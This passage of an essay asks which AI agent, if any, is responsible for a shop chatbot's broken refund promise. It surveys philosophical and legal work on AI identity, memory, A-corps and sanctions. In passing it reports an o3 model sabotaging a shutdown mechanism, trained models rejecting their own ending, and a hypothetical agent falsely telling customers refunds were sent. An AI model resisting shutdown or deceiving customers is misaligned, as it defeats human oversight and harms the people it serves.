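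The two views differ when a shop switches models halfway through a chat. Chalmers's thread survives the switch, but Beckmann and Butlin think a new mind takes over. Their reason is that a model stores intermediate results as it processes each token and consults them when it produces later tokens. By the 101st token, Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, draws on 64,000 of these links to earlier tokens, each carrying 128 numbers. Some of the links seem to carry plans. When researchers asked a Claude model for a line to rhyme with "grab it", a feature standing for "rabbit" was active before the line began. A second model that took over mid-line would receive the words so far but not the plan, and might end with "habit".

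This is also their answer to the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who thinks that no lasting partner exists even within one conversation, because only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step to the next. The stored links are a further connection. For the refund, though, they may matter less than the transcript, because any later model can read a promise in the text, while an unspoken plan to write "rabbit" disappears with the first model.

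The agent could also be the persona, the character that the model adopts, which Beckmann and Butlin define as a stable set of dispositions that we can recognise again. They cite research that located directions in a model's internal activity corresponding to traits such as sycophancy. Pushing the activity along one of these directions changes how the model behaves in almost every setting. On what they call the model-persona view, parts of different conversations belong to one mind if the same model has the same persona in them. The helpful assistant would have both promised and refused. If a hostile user had pushed the model into a malicious persona on Wednesday, a different agent would have refused.

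Keeling and Street (2026) also defend the idea that a character can be psychologically continuous even when several model instances help produce it. But Anna can't establish from the character's manner that she is dealing with the same individual. *This Is So Claude!* (Loi, 2026) compares recognising Claude's style to recognising a David Gilmour guitar solo. An imitator can play in Gilmour's style too, and the style itself isn't an individual present at each performance.

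The last candidate is the whole deployed system, including the model, the shop's instructions, its tools and any memory store. This is probably what Anna has in mind when she complains that "your assistant" promised her a refund. On this view the same agent did both, even if the shop had replaced the model on Tuesday.

| Candidate | Did the same agent promise and refuse? | What could carry the promise to Wednesday |
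|---|---|---|
| The weights | Yes, and it served everyone else who used the model | Nothing, since the weights didn't change |
| One instance | No | Nothing, since Monday's instance has ended |
| The thread | No, unless Wednesday's conversation continues Monday's | The transcript |
| The persona | Yes, if the character was the same | At most a general tendency to keep promises |
| The deployed system | Yes | A note, if the system writes one and finds it again |

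The weights and the persona last until Wednesday but hold no record of the promise, which was in the context of an instance that didn't last. Only the deployed system, or a thread that somebody reopens, can both last and have access to what it said. The ten-minute man is like the deployed system, since he is still there the next day and may or may not have written anything down.

### Asking the model

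Anna could ask the agent on Wednesday whether it was the one she talked to on Monday. Its answer would be poor evidence.

In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained versions of five open models to use "I" for their weights, their running process, their model family, their goal or their preferences. Each version learned from 1,200 short questions and answers, and the answers contained no wishes or value judgments. Hao and Ho then described a second deployment with the same weights, context, goal and preferences, and asked whether it was the model itself. Before training, fewer than 1 per cent of responses said yes. After training, 70 per cent did for models trained to identify with their weights, 80 per cent for those trained on goals, 83 per cent for those trained on preferences, and none for those trained to identify with one running process.

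The training also affected choices. Models became more likely to reject a proposal to end whatever they now identified with. The increase was 45 percentage points for the weights and 52 for the running process, but only 8 for the goal. The models were choosing from listed options in hypothetical scenarios, so the results don't show what they would do in practice. Still, if a developer can change a model's view of who it is with 1,200 examples, an agent saying "that wasn't me" can't settle whether the agent on Wednesday made the promise.

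### Tests of persistence

Perrier and Bennett use "continuity" to mean keeping the same identity during one session, and "persistence" to mean keeping it across separate sessions. The shop's agent could have continuity without persistence if it remembered on Monday afternoon everything Anna wrote that morning in the same chat, but contradicted itself in a new chat on Wednesday.

Natangelo's test for whether a system remains the same interlocutor over time has five axes, and a system must satisfy all of them.

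| Axis | What the system must do | The shop's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Situated memory | Keep important facts, place them in time and recall them when they matter | Knows on Wednesday that it promised a refund on Monday |
| Goal persistence | Keep its aims until it completes or openly revises them | Still means to get Anna her money |
| Autonomous self-correction | Notice its own contradictions and make corrections last | Sees that refusing contradicts the promise |
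| Stylistic and semantic stability | Keep its positions and manner unless it gives a reason for changing | Applies the same refund policy, or explains why it has changed |
| Persona and role continuity | Keep its role and the limits that go with it | Doesn't start promising things that the shop never authorised |

Natangelo illustrates the first axis with a user who mentions a food allergy in one session and asks for help with meals four sessions later. The system ought to bring up the allergy without a reminder, not just have it stored in a file. This seems too strict as a test of being the same interlocutor, though it is a sensible thing to want from an assistant. The ten-minute man would fail the first axis whenever he mislaid his notebook, but his sister wouldn't conclude that she was talking to somebody else. The framework sets no procedures or pass marks, so we can't yet use it to measure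 how close any system comes.

Upreti and colleagues come closer to a measurement. One of their five criteria for agents is temporal continuity, which they score from 0 to 1. An agent that has asserted something should keep asserting it unless it learns otherwise, and should notice when new information conflicts with the old. To test this, an experimenter could plant a contradiction, put more text between a fact and the point where the agent needs it, or extend a session beyond the context window. The score measures how the agent uses its memory, so an agent that stores information very well could still score badly. Upreti and colleagues leave the benchmark to future work.

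Yoshizawa and Kanai (2026), in *Functional Selves and AI Welfare*, propose experiments on what they call a functional self. Its four components are treating some contents as its own, remembering its past, having a model of itself, and having goals by which it evaluates outcomes. Each counts only if it affects what the agent does, so the experimenter changes one thing and looks for changes in later decisions. For example, the shop's memory store could contain either "you promised Anna a refund" or "another agent promised Anna a refund". If the agent treats its own promises as its own, the difference should sometimes affect what it does. Whether it gives the refund would be a bad test, because a good shop assistant should honour a colleague's promise too. Another experiment would remove a commitment and see whether the agent stops making sacrifices for it. Yoshizawa and Kanai expect many current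 agents with memory to pass the basic versions, but they report no results.

Some researchers have begun to measure what persists in an agent. Perrier and Bennett's *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) offers metrics for how well an agent keeps its identity over time and recovers it after a disturbance. *Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) tests whether an agent recalls an explicit description of who it is supposed to be, acts on it and restores it after changes. In two rounds of tests across different models, agents selectively left out parts of the description. This failure is milder than forgetting everything, but it may be harder for a user to notice. If an agent kept its name and cheerful tone but lost the instruction to honour earlier promises, it would seem normal to Anna until she asked for her money.

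### Whether notes make a continuing self

Suppose the shop now adds a memory store. On Monday the agent writes "promised Anna $60 for the kettle", and on Wednesday it reads the note and pays. Yoshizawa and Kanai would say that Wednesday's agent is continuous with Monday's if it holds Monday's promise as its own and uses it in deciding what to do, whether the promise is in a file or in the weights. A store that the agent never consults wouldn't provide this continuity, and a new agent with the same personality but none of the memories wouldn't have it.

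Perrier and Bennett think a memory store doesn't solve the underlying problem. The model never changes and only receives more text, which it may still contradict, especially if someone rewords the question slightly. The agent's boundaries also become unclear, since two agents can share a store and one agent can switch between several.

Part of this objection would also apply to the ten-minute man. His notebook is only text, reading it doesn't repair his brain, and he might misread it. Unreliability is a matter of degree, and researchers can measure it. The point about boundaries is harder to answer. If someone slips a false page into the man's notebook, he is the same man with a false belief, because his body and character don't depend on the page. If someone replaces both of Menon's files, the agent's history and much of its personality change together. The model stays the same, but thousands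 of unrelated agents may share it.

Natangelo argues that today's AI memory features retrieve information without retaining it. Human memory strengthens what matters and lets the rest fade, whereas these systems paste old notes into a new prompt. He doesn't think bigger models or longer context windows will change this. But for keeping a promise, pasting in the right note at the right time may be enough. A man whose memory lasts only ten minutes can still call his sister as promised if an alarm with a message reminds him.

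Some critics think an agent needs a more basic kind of continuity. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, argues that a system has a character of its own only if its emotional episodes accumulate into a history and it has a unified model of itself that ties that history to lasting values. Zare also requires something like a body to regulate, so that things can go well or badly for the system. A log of a thousand refunds might not satisfy these conditions, because the agent could read the log without having been shaped by the episodes in it. If Zare is right, failing to meet the conditions matters most for attributability, which depends on character, and less for whether the agent can explain itself or keep a promise.

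Yoshizawa and Kanai's account has a different weakness when we apply it to responsibility. They hold that which functional self an agent is depends only on its present contents and what they do, so its real history makes no independent difference. They accept that an invented past would be part of the agent's self. If a dishonest customer inserts "promised Ben $500" into the store, the agent may sincerely treat the promise as its own and pay. But it never promised Ben anything, just as the sister with the copied memory never struck the blow. Yoshizawa and Kanai are mainly asking whose interests might deserve protection, and an agent's present state may well be what counts for that purpose. To find out whether an agent made a promise, though, we need a record that neither the agent nor its users can rewrite.

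### Where the comparison with amnesia fails

Menon compares these agents with Jimmie G., a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks. Jimmie had severe Korsakoff's syndrome, and every few minutes he again believed it was 1945. He still responded to music, took part meaningfully in religious services and carried out complex tasks he had learned. Menon concludes that human identity has several supports and can survive the loss of one, while most agents depend on a single store. Menon proposes adding more files, including one for procedures that have worked and one for what matters emotionally.

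The contrast with human patients is a little overdrawn, since an agent that loses its memory store keeps its weights, which hold its skills and general knowledge. Unlike most amnesic patients, though, it can't pick up new skills through practice, because its weights don't change with use. WO, the dental patient, is a closer match. KC's success at reasoning about time can't show what such an agent understands, because a language model, unlike KC, never had any episodic memory to lose.

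Menon also points out that Jimmie was always having experiences, even when he couldn't remember who he was. An agent may have no experiences between two calls to the model. Menon therefore claims only that the files preserve "functional identity", meaning consistent behaviour, values and knowledge.

A larger difference is that an agent can be copied. A shop can start a hundred agents from one saved state on Tuesday morning, all with the note about Anna. If all hundred act on the note, Anna receives $6,000. Nobody has to plan for this with the ten-minute man, because there is only one of him. Yoshizawa and Kanai would count the hundred agents as the same functional self at first, and as increasingly different selves once each has dealt with its own customers.

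An operator can also restore an agent to an earlier state. If the shop goes back to Sunday's version, the agent loses the promise and everything else it has stored since. An agent usually forgets because somebody decided what to store, how long to keep it and when to reset, whereas the ten-minute man forgets because of an injury that nobody chose.

### The Pando problem

All of this assumes that there is an individual to find, which *The Pando Problem*, an essay on AI individuality, questions. Pando is a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens in Utah that grow from one root system. Each tree looks like an individual, because if you cut one down the others still stand, yet the whole grove is arguably a single organism. In a human being, body, mind and motives go together, so when we read that Reinhold Messner climbed Everest, we don't ask which of them reached the summit. In AI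 systems they can be separated. One model can support many characters, and with enough training data another model could probably take over a character fairly faithfully.

The essay warns of two opposite mistakes. People may expect an AI to be more stable than it is because they picture a person, or they may overlook how easily separate copies could act together, since each can predict what the others will do. Beckmann and Butlin are more hopeful about finding minds in these systems, but they too accept that there may be no single correct way to count those minds.

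This is a good reason to stop looking for a single agent in every case, and it complicates the legal task of identifying which AI did something, a problem Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) take up. Some questions about Anna's refund can still be answered. A forester can treat Pando as one organism when a disease is spreading through the roots and as thousands of trees when a trunk is blocking a path. If the agent refused Anna because of a fault in the weights, every shop that uses the model has the same fault, and the model's maker has to fix it. If it refused because nobody had given it anywhere to record the promise, the fault is in one shop's system, and replacing the model wouldn't help.

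## Who answers for an AI agent that does not remember

Anna still doesn't have the $60 that the shop's agent promised her on Monday and refused her on Wednesday. She could blame the agent, the shop that put it on its website or the company that trained the model. Who has to pay her is a separate question, since a shop can owe money for a mistake that was nobody's fault.

### A promise with nobody left to keep it

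One argument starts from the missing memory. Bertina and Shakeri (2026), in *Irresponsible Counselors*, write about people who ask language models for advice on health, love and money, but what they say also applies to the kettle:

1. Because a bare model is stateless, if it gives harmful advice in one session, it neither remembers this in the next nor has any commitment to putting it right.
2. We can say of a human counsellor that she keeps making the same mistake, and expect her to reform. With a model we find only statistical patterns across many separate requests.
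3. It is therefore "technically empty" to say that a model has promised not to do something again.
4. Any lasting memory is outside the model, so anyone assigning responsibility has to look at the people who build and run the whole system.

Those people include the model's developers, the product's designers and the companies that operate the service. Bertina and Shakeri don't think naming them settles who is responsible. None of them controls any particular answer the system gives, and each can blame the others or the system's complexity. Philosophers call the result a responsibility gap, a harm for which nobody seems fully responsible.

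The third step is plausible for a bare model but shows less about a deployed agent. Bertina and Shakeri accept that most counselling systems have some form of memory around the model. The ten-minute man can make a real promise if he has an alarm and a notebook. The shop could have given its agent similar aids, but chose to let it deal with customers without them. Like the man who promised his sister a call and wrote nothing down, the agent forgot on Wednesday because of an earlier choice, but in this case the shop made that choice.

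A model can also reform without remembering what it did wrong. If its developer trains it on examples of wrongly refused refunds, it may stop refusing them. It would have no record of improving, just as the ten-minute man wouldn't remember practising how to walk away from insults.

### Agents that could not promise in the first place

Giving the agent a memory would make no difference to Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, whose argument doesn't mention memory at all:

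1. Moral responsibility requires commitment-bearing agency, which means that an agent's acts express commitments it can answer for.
2. This requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to take one's acts as one's own.
3. Agency of this kind is the free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Systems built on the transformer, the design behind most language models, have neither intrinsic intentionality nor that capacity.
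5. So they are not morally responsible for anything.

Intentionality is the property of being about something. When a woman thinks "there is a dog in the yard," the thought means something to her, and she is mistaken if there is no dog. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer has malfunctioned but hasn't made a mistake. Keshet considers language models to be like the thermometer in this respect.

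The title refers to how a model produces text. The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the software usually picks partly at random among the likely ones. If a hundred customers had typed exactly what Anna typed, perhaps ninety would have got a promise and ten a refusal. Keshet argues that this variation isn't choice, because randomness makes an outcome unpredictable without making anyone its author.

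The ten-minute man, whose memory lasts only ten minutes, meets these conditions easily. When he hits his neighbour, he knows that he is the one doing it and why. If Keshet is right, an AI agent would be less responsible than this man even if it remembered every customer for years.

The fourth premise is the hardest to establish. Keshet allows that physical processes might give rise to intrinsic intentionality, so working by statistics doesn't by itself rule it out for a model. Support for the premise comes mainly from older arguments by the philosopher John Searle and the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who held that handling symbols according to rules doesn't amount to understanding them. Philosophers have disputed those arguments for decades. Keshet's description of training also omits reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own attempts and receives a reward for the successful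 ones. Developers now use this method in addition to training models to predict human text, but Keshet describes only the prediction, with no sampling until models are in use. Models trained by reinforcement learning learn from the results of what they produce, though this doesn't prove that they choose anything.

Followers of Fischer and Ravizza might object that responsibility depends on whether the agent responds to reasons. Suppose the shop's agent agrees to a refund when Anna sends a photograph of the leak, but refuses when she admits that she dropped the kettle. That looks like an intelligible pattern. Keshet replies that models follow correlations and don't recognise reasons as reasons, but doesn't offer a test to distinguish the two.

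Keshet also points out that a model may say in one context that people ought to keep their promises, later justify breaking them, and be unable to reconcile the two. This evidence is weaker if the statements come from separate conversations. A man whose memory lasts ten minutes might contradict at lunch what he said at breakfast, and it would be unfair to call him unprincipled before showing him both statements.

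Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, agrees that models undertake no commitments, but for a different reason. Fenoglio argues that being committed to something means having a place in a practice where others can challenge what you say, sanction you and stop taking your word. No test of a model's abilities could show that it has such a place, because that depends on how other people treat it. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an AI such a place.

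### Giving an AI duties by convention

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* that institutions can hold an AI agent responsible without first settling what it is. They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society gives to something, often to solve a practical problem. Maritime law, for example, lets people sue a ship. The owner may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies, but a court can seize the ship in the harbour and sell it to pay the claim, without anyone having to believe that the ship knows what it did.

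A society can also grant an AI only some of the rights and duties in the bundle. An AI might be able to make contracts and be sued without having the right to vote. Leibo and colleagues worry most about an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it then does harm, a rule that every AI must have a responsible owner won't help the victim. They suggest something like the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave owner set aside for a slave's business dealings, which limited the owner's losses. An AI agent might need registered capital or insurance before it could trade.

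Leibo and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in the comparison with ships. Unlike a ship, an agent facing a sanction could clone itself and acquire new credentials, much as the directors of a failed company sometimes start another one without its debts. Their remedies include registrars who check where an agent came from and deposits that the agent forfeits for misconduct.

They also restrict the proposal to agents that last, keep their state and remember past dealings, so the shop's agent wouldn't qualify. This may be stricter than necessary, because a fund and a register entry can survive any number of resets, and Anna could claim against the fund even if the agent had forgotten her. But convention can't easily give her someone to blame, since she would hardly resent a fund, even if she sued it.

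### Lasting identity and legal persons

Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, consider more demanding criteria because they are discussing natural persons, the legal category that human beings belong to. A state can create and dissolve a company, but it can only recognise a natural person. Their candidate criteria for AI systems are reasoning, autonomy, persistent identity, consciousness or sentience, a firm inclination to act morally, and the ability to make and keep promises. They don't decide which of these are necessary.

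They base their case for persistent identity on Locke's idea of a person, which they apply to promises as well as to blame for past acts. They don't think today's language models qualify, even if a persona shows similar traits across many conversations. They think some robots could be easier to certify, such as one whose hardware stored its long-term memory, did all of its thinking, did none for other systems, and couldn't be backed up.

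Sebo would object that people could be liable for past acts, or complicit in them, even if no agent lasted for more than a few seconds. A less radical reply is that lasting identity doesn't require much memory. The ten-minute man remains the same person because his body, brain and character last. Anna's difficulty is that no single thing makes the shop's agent the same agent over time. A legislature could still turn an AI system into something like a company, even if the system isn't a natural person. Alexander and Simon's criteria apply only to natural persons, so they could agree with Leibo and colleagues about that.

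### Thin and thick identity

Before anyone can sue an AI or its owner, they have to find out which AI caused the harm. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a man in 2030 who lets his AI assistant speed up his internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in agents from several other companies. Three months later, the FBI tells him that his home has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents involved no longer exist, and nobody can say who sent the one that approved the connection.

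Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity that the investigators might want to establish. Thin identity ties each act of an AI to a human principal, the person or company it was acting for. Thick identity sorts AIs into lasting units, each with stable and coherent goals. Thin identity is enough to sue the principal. Anna can easily identify the principal because the shop's name is at the top of the page.

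They think thick identity matters because punishing principals won't always prevent harm. If a Wal-Mart employee murders people, it would be perverse if the law could punish only Wal-Mart. The company may have had no way of knowing what he planned, but he could have chosen not to kill anyone. Likewise, an AI agent may pursue goals that its owner never gave it and can't always monitor.

Punishment deters an agent only if it affects whatever has the goals. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, one of whom always gets the blame for what either does. If the guilty twin cares nothing for her sister, punishing the sister won't deter her. But if both are satisfied as long as either gets what she wants, punishing one leaves the other free to carry on for both, so only punishing both will work. Copies of an AI might resemble either pair, and we can't tell which by counting the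 copies.

### A company run by AIs

Arbel and colleagues propose to solve both problems with an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which humans own and AIs run. It would work like this:

1. A human owner registers the A-corp in a public register, which records who owns it.
2. An AI manager receives a secret digital key. With it, the manager can spend the A-corp's money, sign contracts and settle lawsuits.
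3. The manager gives other AIs tokens with narrower powers, such as permission to spend up to $100, and can take them back.
4. A bank or customer checks each token against the register before accepting what the agent does. Every act leaves a signed record.
5. If the A-corp breaks a contract or injures someone, the victim sues it and collects from its assets.

The register establishes thin identity. Thick identity is supposed to emerge without anyone looking inside the models. An agent needs resources, above all computing power, to pursue any goal. A manager that shares its key with an AI that has different goals may lose money to those goals, so it has a reason to share control only with AIs that share its own. Some managers will get this wrong, but their A-corps will tend to run out of money and disappear. The A-corps that survive should behave like single agents that have resources to lose.

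Suppose the shop's agents worked for an A-corp, and the instance that Anna spoke to on Monday had a token authorising refunds of up to $100. Its signed promise to refund $60 would still bind the A-corp on Wednesday, even if no agent remembered it. Neither the agent nor its users could secretly rewrite that record. The A-corp couldn't argue that Monday's instance was somebody else, because the law would not recognise any agent below the level of the A-corp.

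Anna might still be worse off than she is now. Owners of an A-corp would normally have limited liability, so if the A-corp had only $40 left, she might get no more than that. Courts could make the owner pay if, for example, the owner had put in too little money or used the A-corp as a cover for fraud. Arbel and colleagues also say that existing agency law would bind people who authorise an A-corp to negotiate for them, which might let Anna claim from the shop after all. They defend limited liability as a way to encourage owners to register, but would accept stricter rules if experience showed they were needed.

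An owner who dislikes how the AIs spend an A-corp's money might also take everything out as dividends and close the company, as Arbel and colleagues concede in a footnote. They expect that owners of profitable A-corps would often prefer to let the AIs use some of the assets for the AIs' own goals. That may be true of a flourishing business, but owners seem less likely to leave assets in one that is about to lose a lawsuit.

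The incentives also work only if some AI in charge has goals that last longer than a conversation. An agent whose only aim is to finish the present chat has no reason to care whether the A-corp can afford computing power next month. A manager with a memory could care and could supervise such agents, but the scheme would then depend on the manager's continuity. Badly run A-corps would fail even if no AI cared, but this selection could take a long time, and customers would bear some of the losses in the meantime.

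Finally, a register of AIs doesn't exist. Arbel and colleagues don't expect voluntary registration to be enough, because a pedestrian can't check the credentials of the AI driving the car that hits him, and some people, such as money launderers, would prefer not to check. They think the law will eventually have to require registration for AIs that act in public.

### What a sanction could change

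Punishment can influence a person because they are still there afterwards and can act differently. Even the ten-minute man can fear prison before he commits a crime. By the time Anna complains, the instance that made the promise has ended, so a sanction can affect later conversations only by changing something that carries over into them.

| Sanction | What it changes | Whether the change survives a reset | Main difficulty |
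|---|---|---|---|
| Ending one instance | Nothing that would have lasted anyway | No | The next conversation starts from the same point |
| A fine on an A-corp | The money it has for computing and other needs | Yes | Something in charge has to notice the loss and respond |
| A fine on the shop | The shop's profits | Yes | The shop may be unable to predict what its agent does |
| Retraining | The weights | Yes | It also changes the model for other users |
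| Narrower permissions | What the system can do | Yes, until somebody restores them | It doesn't compensate Anna |
| Withdrawing the system | Whether it runs at all | Yes | The owner may start a similar one |

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that fines or imprisonment would deter AI agents, which by default don't value money or freedom. Arbel and colleagues answer that a fine can deter an agent that only needs money for some other goal, provided it learns that a certain act would lose it money. This answer works better for an agent that manages a warehouse and buys its own stock than for one that serves shop customers and remembers nothing from one customer to the next.

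There is a little experimental evidence from *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026), in which AI agents lived in a simulated society with rules and penalties. Most agents that received a sanction committed another crime, after a median of one hour of game time. But one agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions. Its profile included an instruction to create conflict, and it treated being reported as more conflict, so we can learn little from the result about agents with ordinary instructions. Still, a lack of information need not be the reason an agent reoffends, because Anchor could read the sanctions and carried on. Changing its profile would probably have done more to stop it than another penalty.

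Retraining is the most direct way to change an agent that keeps no memories, because every later instance uses the new weights. It is closer to treatment than to punishment, because it works whether or not the agent ever learns what it did wrong. Retraining the model because of Anna's refund might also change how it behaves for thousands of other businesses.

Shutdown reliably stops a system from doing more harm, but whether it threatens the agent depends on what the agent counts as its own end. Arbel and colleagues describe tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 early runs. When the instructions added that the machine held the model's only copy, models that already resisted shutdown resisted it more. So the threat of ending one copy might have little effect on a model that treats other copies as itself. Alexander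 and Simon distinguish a pause that preserves a system's weights and state from permanent deletion. A pause restricts the system's liberty, as detention does for a person, but the system may lose nothing by it, while a prisoner loses part of a lifetime.

Developers could try to make agents fear sanctions by giving them a lasting interest in money or survival. Kolt warns that this could set them against their owners and lead them to resist being switched off. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) adds that such a system might conceal its defects to keep its authority. It would be reckless to create that danger so that fines could deter a refund assistant.

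Narrowing an agent's permissions can work as a sanction even if the agent fears and remembers nothing. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that after a verified breach, parties that deal with the agent should reduce what they let it do, in proportion to the breach, and restore its standing once someone has remedied the breach. These parties keep the record, so the sanction still works if the agent forgets the breach. The legal effects fall on the person or company behind the agent.

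According to *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025), there is no accountability without a sanction. If so, the shop's agent is accountable only in a very weak sense, because the useful sanctions either work through the people who run it or just repair the agent. The chapter also cites a narrower view, in which the sanction that matters is for failing to answer questions. This view would fit Anna's case fairly well, since a court could penalise the shop for running an agent that can't say what it told a customer two days ago.

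### The law in late 2026

Courts still look for a human being or a company to hold liable, and an AI agent can't be a defendant. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal decided a dispute much like Anna's. The airline's chatbot had told a grieving passenger that he could claim a reduced fare after his flight, which the airline's policy didn't allow. The tribunal took Air Canada to suggest that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It rejected this and ordered the airline to pay damages.

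Legislatures have gone a little further towards giving software legal recognition of its own. Wyoming and Tennessee let organisations register even if an algorithm governs them, but neither state's law creates anything like an A-corp.

Responsibility is harder to assign for wrongs that require intent. Suppose the shop's agent tells customers that their refunds are on the way when it has sent nothing, because it has found that this ends conversations quickly. Nobody at the shop intended to deceive anyone, and if an AI can't intend anything either, there may seem to have been no deceit. Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* (2026) that courts can treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose without making the AI a person. They propose factors for courts to use in deciding when to attribute intent, and apply their framework to recent litigation, including wrongful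 death claims against the provider of an AI chatbot.

Their evidence includes experiments in which agents persisted with goals and developed their own strategies. Memory could matter here as evidence, because a plan is easy to find if an agent keeps it in its notes and returns to it for thirty days, as the ten-minute man did with his fraud. An agent that starts afresh each time might still mislead every customer because of a tendency in its weights. That would look more like a defect than a scheme, although the customers would lose just as much.

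### Who owes Anna the money

The answers below are inferences from these writers' positions, because none of them discusses the kettle case. Each answer assumes that Monday's agent had the shop's permission to promise refunds.

| Position | Who owes the $60 | Whether the agent is to blame |
|---|---|---|
| Bertina and Shakeri | The shop, perhaps with a claim against its suppliers | No, since the model can't stand by a promise |
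| Keshet | The shop | No, and a better memory wouldn't change this |
| Leibo and colleagues | The shop; a fund held for the agent if it had no owner | Only if a convention made it useful to say so |
| Alexander and Simon | The shop | No, since it isn't a lasting person |
| Arbel and colleagues | The A-corp if there is one, and otherwise the shop | They set blame aside and ask what would deter it |
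| Present law | The shop, in most places | The question doesn't arise |

The dispute about what the agent is makes almost no difference to a $60 refund from a shop that is still trading. It would matter much more if the shop had closed and its agent were still taking orders. Anna might then be unable to find anyone on Keshet's list of responsible humans, and a fund or an A-corp might be the only thing left to claim against.

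The shop is probably at fault as well as liable. It let an agent make promises without giving it any way to keep them, and unlike the ten-minute man, the shop could remember on Tuesday that it had done so. Some of the fault would move to the supplier if it had sold the shop a memory store that didn't work. The shop would have a better defence if Anna had tricked the agent into promising her $60,000, because she could hardly have believed that the agent had authority to do that.

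Anna still has to show that the agent made the promise. If she didn't save Monday's conversation, the only copy may be on the shop's servers, and the shop may have deleted it. In *Wilson*, the robbery case, the appeal court wanted the defendant to have the benefit of the doubt about what he had forgotten. A court could reasonably do something similar for Anna, especially since the shop chose which records to keep, while Wilson had no choice about what he forgot.
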